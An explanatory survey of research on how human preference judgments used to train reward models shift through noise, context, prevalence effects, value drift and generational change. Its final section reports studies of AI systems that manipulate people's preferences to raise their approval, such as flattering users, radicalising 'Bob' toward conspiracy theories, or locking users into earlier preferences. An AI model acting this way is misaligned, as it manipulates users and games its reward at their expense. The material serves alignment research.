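Users can supply some of the missing context by saying what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models use such statements. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a prompt to fit each response. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", the terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, while the chatty one fits a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

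The best of 24 reward models picked the intended response out of four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for choosing between two responses was 70%. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation picked the intended response from four about 30% of the time.

The prompts contain the preference, so hidden context can't explain these errors. They come from the learned copy of the judgment function, which apparently gives too much weight to what people generally like and too little to what this person has asked for. A weakness of the test is that real users might sometimes prefer a response other than the intended one. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, other language models checked how well they matched, and the researchers inspected a random fifth of the tasks by hand.

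### What response times add

People can't always say what they want, so Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to infer it from a few choices each person has made. Their network takes these choices as part of its input and predicts the person's next one without retraining. They found that it adapts better to unfamiliar people when its input also includes how long each choice took.

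The idea comes from a standard model in psychology called drift-diffusion. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and chooses when the total reaches a boundary. If one response scores d points higher than the other, the evidence drifts towards it at rate d, so strong preferences produce quick choices. Record each choice as +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. With boundaries at ½ and −½,

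average choice = tanh(d/2) and average time = tanh(d/2) / (2d).

Dividing the first by the second leaves 2d, a direct measure of how strong the preference is.

When the preference strength d is 1, the first response wins 73% of the time, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. When d is 3, it wins 95% of the time, the average choice is 0.91 and the average time is 0.15. The average choice only doubles when d triples, but the ratio of average choice to average time rises from 2 to 6, in proportion to d.

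Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their network can't adapt correctly to every new judge from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, because it would have to undo the tanh curve with a fixed linear rule. They call this a fundamental limit of such data, which seems too strong. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula from scratch to enough varied choices by the new judge could recover the strengths of that judge's preferences without any timing data.

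In simulations with judges unlike those in training, adding response times raised the simplified network's accuracy from 78% to 89% and raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88%. It slightly lowered accuracy on judges like those in training. Sun and colleagues also used records of 42 people choosing between pairs of food gambles. Given 16 choices from people who weren't in its training data, GPT-2 predicted their other choices correctly 63.1% of the time without response times and 70.5% with them.

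Comparing two essays takes much longer than choosing food, and someone who spends four minutes on the essays may just be reading them. A company would have to separate reading time from hesitation before it could use the method on long texts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that preference datasets usually omit time on task, so the company would also have to record it.

### When blue dots become rare

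A person's judgment can also depend on the other cases they have seen. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that when one kind of case becomes rare, people start to count other cases as that kind.

In the first study, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and each dot stayed on the screen for half a second. For some students, half the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout. For the others, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side, and that share then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw the steady mix judged the same way at the end as at the start.

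Six more studies varied the design.

| Study | People | Task | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is this dot blue? | Blue dots fall from 50% to 6% |
| 2 | 39 | Same | Researchers announce the fall beforehand |
| 3 | 91 | Same | Researchers ask some students to stay consistent, and offer some of them money |
| 4 | 37 | Same | The fall is sudden for some students |
| 5 | 22 | Same | Blue dots rise from 6% to 50% |
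| 6 | 48 | Is this face a threat? | Threatening faces fall from 50% to 6% |
| 7 | 84 | Should this research go ahead? | Unethical proposals fall from 33% to 4% |

The concept expanded in every study where its examples became rare. In study 5, where blue dots became common, the concept of blue shrank, and students stopped calling some dots blue.

Study 3 tested whether people can resist the effect if they try. Some students were told to give the same answer if a dot came up again. Others were also told that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. In the statistical model, the effect measured 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the prize. The instruction alone didn't help, while adding the prize made the effect about 30% smaller than with no instruction. The prize was a weak incentive, so professional raters might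 still do better.

The seventh study is the closest to rating AI responses because the students read text and made an ethical judgment. They approved or rejected 240 short proposals for research on human subjects, as if they sat on a review committee. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones using ratings from several hundred other people. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

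### Rival explanations

Visual adaptation to purple can't explain why judgments of written proposals changed, though it may have affected how students judged the dots. Students may also have expected about half the dots to be blue and tried to use both keys equally often. Study 2 makes this less likely, because the effect still appeared after the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common.

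Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, offers a more general explanation. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among all the items. Suppose colours run evenly from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue), and a judge calls a dot blue if the average of its position and rank is above 50%. When half the dots come from the blue half of the range, a dot at 45 has a position and rank of 45%, so the judge says it isn't blue. When only 6% come from the blue half, 85% of all dots are more purple than this one, so its rank rises to 85%. Its position is still 45%, so its average is now 65% and the judge calls it blue.

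The boundary in this example moves from 50 down to about 35, so the judge still reports 35% of dots as blue when only 6% come from the blue side. Levari argued in a 2022 paper that range-frequency effects can explain the original findings.

If this is right, comparisons should be less vulnerable than approval ratings. Position and rank both increase with blueness, so a judge picking the bluer of two dots should pick the same one whatever the mix. But responses from a language model differ in many qualities at once, and a change in the mix could reverse a choice by changing how much a judge cares about one quality relative to another.

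Other research found the opposite effect: people searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, tend to miss a larger share of them as the targets become rarer. In 2021 Lyu, Levari and colleagues traced the difference to feedback. Without feedback, people facing few targets became more willing to label an ambiguous item a target, as in the dot studies. When they learned after each answer whether it was right, they became less willing. People who rate AI responses seldom get such feedback, because their own verdict is usually the only standard available. In this respect they are more like the students judging dots.

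### Criteria that form during grading

Other features of earlier cases, besides their mix, can also matter. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people work out what they want from an AI system while they grade its outputs. The team built EvalGen, which helps developers write automatic checks for a language model. The developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners tried it, most of them on a task that involved extracting names from tweets.

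Shankar and colleagues observed what they call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat names taken from hashtags, said that "it's hard to know until you see it".

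One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was bad, to match earlier marks. If a company rewards raters for consistency, as is common, raters whose standards have changed may keep judging by their old ones. A reward model will then learn standards the raters no longer hold.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in experts. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users read three prompts each and wrote criteria for a good response. They then read three AI responses to each prompt and added to or revised their criteria. The dietitians had no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand before they read the responses, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

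Some of the new criteria look like standards the experts had held all along. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling after a response suggested them, and would presumably have agreed with that rule beforehand. Other criteria reflected what was in the responses. Lay users often asked for clear visual formatting from the start, but the experts added criteria about it only after reading responses with features such as headings and bullet points. They also added criteria about an encouraging tone after reading responses that had one. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is useful refinement or overfitting to the examples. Everyone read the same responses, so the study can't show whether a different set would have led the dietitians to different criteria.

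### Does the mix change how people judge AI responses?

If h stands for the cases a person has already seen, the probability of a judgment is P(j|x,h). A company that records only x sees P(j|x), which averages over these histories. When the mix of situations changes (covariate shift), people's histories change too, which can change P(j|x) (concept drift). Levari and colleagues' results are therefore an exception to the assumption that the process producing judgments doesn't depend on how common each case is.

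This could easily happen during AI training, because developers work to make bad responses rare. Suppose a company reduces the share of rude responses from 50% to 6%, and its raters start to mark merely blunt ones as rude. Reported rudeness will fall by less than actual rudeness. If the company retrains its reward model on the new labels, the assistant will also learn to avoid bluntness, even though nobody decided that bluntness was a fault.

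The two studies of grading make this more plausible, because both found that AI outputs influenced people's standards, but neither shows that raters respond to how common a kind of response is. Shankar and colleagues had no comparison group, and Szymanski and colleagues recorded people's criteria but not whether their verdicts on the same response changed over time. The students in the dot studies also made hundreds of quick decisions along a single scale, while a rater may spend several minutes comparing two responses with written guidelines at hand.

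A direct test would place the same borderline responses in two sets, one where half of the other responses are bad and one where 6% are. Randomly assigning raters to the sets would make their values and expertise the same on average, so a difference in how they judge the borderline responses would come from the share of bad responses in the set.

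## Whether people's values change or only their answers

A rater who approves an answer on Monday and rejects it on Friday may have come to want something different, but people also contradict themselves when nothing about them has changed. Someone who picks response A over response B with a fixed probability of 0.9 each time will give two different answers 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the probability is 0.7, which is still a clear preference, the answers will differ 42% of the time.

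A changed answer can have at least three causes. Noise is variation around a fixed probability, for example because of a slip or a distraction. In preference formation, a person has no settled view and acquires one by thinking about cases, as some of the dietitians may have done when they read AI responses. In value drift, a person's settled view changes, and the change lasts. The table gives an example of each, with two answers in one week and two more a year later.

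| | Chance of picking A, first week | Chance of picking A, a year later | Two answers in the first week differ | Two answers a year later differ | One answer from each differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Formation | 50% | 90% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| Drift | 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 82% |

A single changed answer is consistent with all three rows. To tell the rows apart, a researcher has to ask the same question several times close together and again much later. If p₁ and p₂ are the early and late probabilities of picking A, then an early and a late answer differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average disagreement within each period leaves (p₁ − p₂)², which is 0 for noise, 16 percentage points in the formation example and 64 in the drift example. Squaring makes smaller changes hard to detect. If the probability falls from 0.9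 to 0.7, answers disagree 34% of the time between periods and an average of 30% within them.

The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the last. But people who remember what they said a few minutes ago may repeat it, which makes disagreement within a session too low. A bad mood that lasts a whole session also raises disagreement between sessions, even though values haven't changed. Moods should add about as much disagreement after a week as after a year, whereas drift should add more as the gap grows. The best sign of drift is therefore disagreement between sessions that exceeds the disagreement within one session and increases with the time between them. Even then, the person may have learned new facts and kept the same values.

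### Kidney choices over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about a patient:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- hours of work per week expected after the transplant
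- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

The researchers invited participants to five sessions of 60 choices each. A session took about 22 minutes, and the next one followed about 45 hours later on average. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Of those 404, 318 completed at least four sessions and 132 completed all five.

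Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new random order each time. In two of them, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other patient. In two more, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient.

For each participant and repeated scenario, Keswani and colleagues define response stability as

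RS = (times the person chose their more common answer) / (times they saw the scenario).

Response stability (RS) runs from 0.5 to 1, and response instability is 1 − RS. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six scenarios and was lowest for the two easy ones.

Instability is the share of a person's answers that differ from their usual one, so it's lower than the share of pairs of answers that differ. The person who picks A with a fixed probability of 0.9 has an instability of about 10%, although 18% of pairs differ. Fixed probabilities between 0.80 and 0.94 would produce roughly the whole range the study found. The measure also makes people who answer at random look more consistent than they are. Someone who flips a coin six times gets the more common result 66% of the time on average, so their instability would be 34% instead of 50%.

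Every repeated scenario appeared twice within each session as well as across sessions, so drift could be tested directly by comparing disagreement within sessions to disagreement between them. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and its stability measure pools all the answers. With 404 people, six scenarios and at least three sessions each, there should be about 7,000 pairs of answers within sessions. That is probably enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points, and Keswani and colleagues have published the data, so anyone could run the test. Until someone does, the 6–20% figure is evidence that people's answers vary, but not that their values changed.

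Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it was higher when people found a scenario difficult, gave weight to more facts, or took longer to decide. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the first pattern from noise alone. If a person scores one patient 2.2 points above the other, they choose that patient 90% of the time and give different answers to a repeated question 18% of the time. With a lead of only 0.4 points, those figures are 60% and 48%. The drift-diffusion model from the previous section also predicts slower choices when two options are close. These associations help show where noise is greatest, but someone with constant values could produce them.

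### Do people's rules change between sessions?

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule behind a person's choices. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, and then had each pair of session models predict the person's choices on 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

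MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.7.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This is the study's most direct evidence of drift, since pure noise shouldn't increase with time. But the relationship is weak. Squaring the correlation shows that the time gap accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how session pairs rank on stability.

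Preference formation could also explain this, because the first and fifth sessions, which are furthest apart, also differ most in how much practice people have had. Comparing the agreement between sessions 1 and 2 with the agreement between sessions 4 and 5 could separate the two explanations. The later pair should agree more if people were forming a view, while both pairs should agree about equally if their values were drifting steadily.

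Much of the disagreement between session models arises because 60 choices are too few to determine a rule with eight facts, not because people changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, asked fewer than 50 people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions. People changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, similar to the larger study. Models fitted to different sessions agreed on about 80% of predictions, but even models fitted to choices that followed one rule perfectly agreed on only 88–89%. So more than half of the 20% disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed or made a slip. Noise in people's choices would account for some of the rest, and what remains is an upper limit on real change.

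### Fatigue, simplification or reflection

To learn how people change, Keswani and colleagues split participants into four groups at the median of each kind of stability. They also used entropy to measure how widely each person spread weight across the eight facts. Entropy is 0 for someone who uses a single fact and highest for someone who weighs all eight equally.

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Session models | People | Spread of weight across facts |
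|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Low at first, then falls |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Higher at first, then falls |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest, and stays high |

A split at the median always labels about half the people unstable, however steady they are. The first and last groups are also the largest, which is unsurprising because someone who chooses noisily will contradict themselves on the repeated scenarios, and their 60 choices will give a different model each session.

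Keswani and colleagues suggest that the last group significantly changed how much weight they gave the facts. Their evidence is that "model shift" correlated with session number at 0.74 in this group. But model shift is a running total of squared differences between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall. If noise alone adds 0.1 each time, the total goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and it correlates strongly with session number even though the person's rule stayed the same. We therefore can't learn anything about a person from the upward trend, though we may from the size of the total.

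The falling entropy in the first two groups is harder to dismiss. These people came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. For example, a person might begin by weighing years of life against dependent children and end by looking only at years of life. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have become mentally tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices represent them better. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices, in which case their later choices represent them better.

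Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone don't separate these readings, but the timing of those choices could help. Fatigue should build up during a 22-minute session and mostly wear off before the next one two days later. A view reached through practice should still be there when the next session starts. Boredom with the whole study would be harder to distinguish from a changed view, because it could also carry over.

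The participants' own accounts give some support to the shortcut reading. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. In the two groups with stable answers, these ratings were further from the weights inferred from their choices, apparently because people said they used more facts than they did. If they thought those facts mattered, their simpler choices left out something they valued. This evidence is weak, though, because the difference between groups was only borderline significant and disappeared when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

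People may also have no settled preference until someone asks. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can fully reverse from one task to another, even when the same people do both. It concludes that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot, as they do with preferences between products. In that case, there is no good way to say which of two answers was the "true" one, and a developer would learn more by giving people both tasks than by repeating one.

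### What unstable answers do to predictions

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict people's choices. One of them, a neural network version of Bradley-Terry, learned from 80% of a person's choices and predicted the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, which learned from everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 had a higher error rate than the Bradley-Terry model for every group.

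Noise alone would produce a gap like this. If someone picks A with a fixed probability of 0.9, even a perfect model of them is wrong 10% of the time, and at 0.75 it's wrong 25% of the time. Drift would instead make the error grow as the model's training data got older.

The researchers also tested for this by training the neural network on one session and tracking its errors on later ones. For the most unstable group, the error grew significantly in three out of four cases, but the growth was small compared with the initial error. In their regression for models trained on the first session, the error for the most unstable group rises from about 27% at the tenth later choice to 31% at the 240th. For the most stable group, it rises from about 15% to 17%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore appears before anyone has had much time to change.

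Two weeks is a short time for values to change, and the participants were members of the public who had probably never thought about allocating kidneys. Their answers are better evidence of noise and of preferences being formed than of values drifting. Surveys that ask the same people the same questions for years are more useful for studying drift.

### The same questions two years apart

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, interviewed three groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used 183 of the survey's questions to compare two accounts of how people answer. The questions cover opinions on subjects such as abortion, race and free speech, and habits such as going to church.

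In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline U, and temporary influences ν push the answer y away from it:

y_t = U + ν_t.

In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change carries over:

y_t = y_(t−1) + ν_t.

The two models differ in how best to predict a person's third answer. If changes don't last, the first and second answers are equally informative. If they do last, the second is a better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate

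expected y₃ = α + β(φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁),

where β is how well the earlier answers predict the third one, and φ is the weight on the second answer. φ is 0.5 if all change is temporary and approaches 1 if changes last. On most items it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and on about 40% of them there was no evidence of any lasting change.

The logic is easier to see with a yes-or-no question asked in three interviews. Someone who says yes with a fixed probability of 0.9 each time changes their answer between the first two interviews 18% of the time. Their third answer matches the second in half of those cases, since yes-no-no has a probability of 0.9% and no-yes-yes 8.1%, for a total of 9%. The proportion is one half for any fixed probability. If clearly more than half of the people who change keep their new answer, some of them have changed for good.

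One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all change were temporary, about 129 of them would be expected to keep the new answer, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

This probably understates the number by half. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 were wavering, 37 + 110 = 147 people would have kept their new answer. Those 37 people would be 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey report a surplus below 1% on most items and never above 5%, so with the same correction lasting change would still be rare, below about 2% on most items and below 10% on all of them. In another example, from *Nobody (really) changes*, 227 of the 424 people who changed kept their new answer.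 That is only 15 more than expected, a surplus that chance alone could easily produce.

People can have a settled disposition without a firm opinion. Someone with no view on government spending may build an answer from whatever comes to mind, and still give answers that vary around the same average for years. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley's dissertation, therefore distinguishes durable opinions from answers that people construct when asked. Both fit the settled dispositions model, but only durable opinions give a developer preferences worth predicting precisely.

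φ also has a blind spot. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the change and φ doesn't register it. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, addressed this with a method that uses all three answers and can allow the average to move. They analysed each of the three groups of people separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. A stricter model in which people have fixed baselines and the average never moves still fitted 83% of cases acceptably. Only three items favoured active updating in all three groups, and all three concern what people do or own: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

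### Where adults do change

The item with the highest φ was confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government. Most of the change came from the group interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, for whom φ was 0.95. Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, so the same words referred to different people. In the group interviewed entirely under Obama, φ was 0.57. People may have applied the same standards to a different administration, which would still look like drift in the data. The same problem could arise for a reward model when a prompt includes a phrase like "the president" or "the latest phone" and calls for an opinion.

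Changed answers to questions about gay rights are more likely to reflect changed values. All six of these questions showed lasting change, during a period when Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also rose considerably in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak evidence that individuals were changing their minds, and concluded that the rise came mostly from younger generations with different views. Using a later method, they found lasting change on marijuana in at least one of the three groups, so the two issues may differ less than they first seemed to.

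Of the 108 items with any sign of lasting change, 22 showed a consistent age difference, and on most of those younger people changed more. On whether people can be trusted and whether someone is liberal or conservative, all evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. On eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people changed more. They may not have needed a view on that question until their own parents grew old, in which case they were forming a view late rather than drifting from one they already held.

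### Change over decades

A few years may be too short to see slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years. A model that let each person's answers move gradually in their own direction fitted best for 297 of 428 survey items, while a model that gave each person a fixed baseline fitted best for 112. Lersch concluded that new experiences can lastingly change adults' views.

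Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the disagreement with Kiley and Vaisey is mostly about emphasis. Lersch found lasting change on most items, but it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Specific experiences can have larger effects. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study in which a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences moved people's belief in moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with not going to college, the largest effect that study found.

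Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much change matters. They analysed 609 items on attitudes, beliefs, values and behaviour from seven surveys in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, Switzerland and the United States, and divided the variance in people's answers to each item into three parts.

| Source of variance | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
| Lasting change within people | 3–8% |
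| Temporary fluctuation and measurement error | 22–37% |

Fluctuation is thus several times as large as lasting change. Lasting change makes up a median of 9% of what remains after excluding fluctuation, and at most 26% on any item. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were among the most stable, and life satisfaction and personal finances among the least. On more than 80% of the US items, lasting change made up a smaller share for college graduates than for others.

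These shares depend on some simplifications. The method assumes that people change at a steady rate, so it would count part of a sudden conversion, and any change that someone later reverses, as fluctuation. It also counts people who changed before the first interview as stably different. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last interview from each survey, the share due to change usually fell, which suggests that following people for longer would reveal more change.

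In practice, a developer needs to know whether modelling change would improve predictions. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, presented at a conference in August 2026, tested this on a British survey by predicting answers that had been left out of the analysis. On several questions, allowing for systematic change improved the predictions only a little. When a developer already knows what someone thought a few years ago, also knowing which way their views were moving often adds little.

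### Generations

Societies can still change a great deal while most adults stay as they are. In 1972, over 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey note that three decades later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

Suppose 30% of people born before some date approve of something and 80% of those born later do. When each group makes up half of the adult population, 55% approve. When the older group has shrunk to 10%, 75% approve, even though nobody has changed their mind. The judgment function changes because different people are making the judgments, as when a company replaces expert raters with novices.

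Separate surveys make it hard to tell how much of a trend comes from generations replacing one another. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, explains that researchers want to estimate the effects of age, current events and generation, but have only two independent facts from which to estimate all three. Since the survey year equals birth year plus age, a rise of one point per calendar year is indistinguishable from a rise of one point per year of age combined with one point per later year of birth. Separating the three effects requires an extra assumption, such as that ageing has little effect.

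Surveys that follow the same people can show how much individuals change, because a new generation can't alter the average of a fixed group. They suggest that individuals usually change too slowly to explain the largest shifts. If attitudes follow a bell curve and everyone moved in the same direction at Lersch's average rate, 40% support for banning interracial marriage would fall only to about 32% in thirty years. So either generational replacement caused most of the actual decline, or individuals changed much faster than usual on this issue, as they later did on gay marriage. According to Edelmann and colleagues, an earlier analysis across many issues found that generational replacement plays a somewhat larger role than change affecting people of all ages at once, though on every issue some individuals changed their views.

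A developer who collects judgments from a fixed group of adults can expect most of their general attitudes to last for several years, except on highly public controversies and among people under 30. If the developer replaces those adults with younger ones, the data may change much faster than any individual's attitudes did. The surveys don't cover judgments of particular AI responses, which depend on more passing influences than general attitudes do. They also ended by 2021, before chatbots became popular, so they can't show how steady people's views are when an AI system helps form them.

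## AI systems that change the people they learn from

Fatigue, news and new generations can all change people's judgments, and so can an AI system trained on those judgments. If a chatbot flatters its users until they expect flattery, they will rate critical answers lower, and the next round of training will teach the chatbot to criticise even less.

Let π be the system's policy, its rule for choosing what to do. The judgment function now depends on π, because the policy affects how common each state of the judge is:

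P_π(j|x) = Σ P_π(θ|x) P(j|x,θ).

Suppose 30% of users who expect flattery approve of a critical answer, compared with 70% of other users. If the chatbot raises the share who expect flattery from 20% to 80%, approval of the same answer falls from 62% to 38%. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because it needs a fixed judgment function. A system that maximises approval can also get it by changing what people like, as well as by giving them what they already like.

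### Rewards that depend on the person's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a world that moves from state to state as a system acts, with one reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP adds the state of the person:

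⟨S, Θ, A, T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a), R_θ⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the world, Θ is the set of possible states of the person, and A is the set of actions available to the system. If the world is in state s and the person is in state θ, T gives the probability that action a leads to s′ and θ′. R_θ(s,a,s′) is the score that a person in state θ would give to the step from s to s′ through action a. A person can also score steps that would happen while they are in a different state. For example, someone sober can have a firm view about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk.

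If one policy gets the highest score under every state the person could reach, the system can follow it. If no policy does, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which state's scores to use.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100, respectively.

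Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The natural Bob would score ten steps of this at −1,000 in total.

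Real-time reward can favour a policy that the person rejects in every state. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states, but over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185.

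Influencing the person raises the total score only because every score is 20 points higher in the second state. Comparisons reveal only score differences within one state, so a company that adds up scores across a person's states relies on information its comparison data don't contain. Click counts can be added across states, but someone who clicks twice as often isn't necessarily twice as well off.

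### Lock-in to earlier preferences

A company could remove the incentive to change Bob by learning his preferences once and using those scores from then on, which Carroll and colleagues call "initial reward". If the company asks the natural Bob, the system does not change him, but if it asks when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

Suppose Bob then returns to his natural state by chance and wants the system to stop. The system will show him another conspiracy theory anyway, because the old scores put that 200 points above doing nothing. This is lock-in, where the system holds Bob to his earlier preferences and undoes later changes. Retraining may not help, because a company that asks Bob again will probably find him in the state where the system has kept him, and he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

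Lock-in can also begin from a less extreme starting point. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, likes to hear while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those thoughts when Charlie would otherwise have begun to question them.

Maximising initial reward can also change people in ways that make them unhappy. Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial scores motivates him to become one. Derek then finds that he hates the life and scores it at −10 at every step, but the system keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted this.

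### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, including the two above.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Causes lock-in, and makes Derek a poet |
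| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that path, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they change | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and still allows clickbait |
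| Privileged reward | One state that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to know which state is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive. Even with a single step, it favours converting Bob, because the converted Bob gives his conversion 100, while the natural Bob would have given being left alone only 10. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to final reward, since raters judge a response after reading all of it. A response that flatters raters or hides information from them can therefore influence them to score it higher. The researchers admit the comparison is a stretch, because it treats every word as a chance to change the rater's preferences.

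ParetoUD is their own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that the person, in every state they could reach, would rate the policy at least as high as inaction. Among such policies, the system picks one where no alternative is better by the standards of one state without being worse by those of another. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. It does nothing for Bob, because the natural Bob objects to any conspiracy theory.

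Several of these notions also need a definition of inaction. For a therapy chatbot, inaction could mean staying silent, but a recommender system has to put something at the top of the page. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

They argue that a ninth notion may not do better, because the numbers in a DR-MDP may never be enough to identify the right behaviour. They support this with a second example that has the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but exercise energises her, and she then scores nudges at 100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the scores and transitions can do both, because they are the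 same in the two cases.

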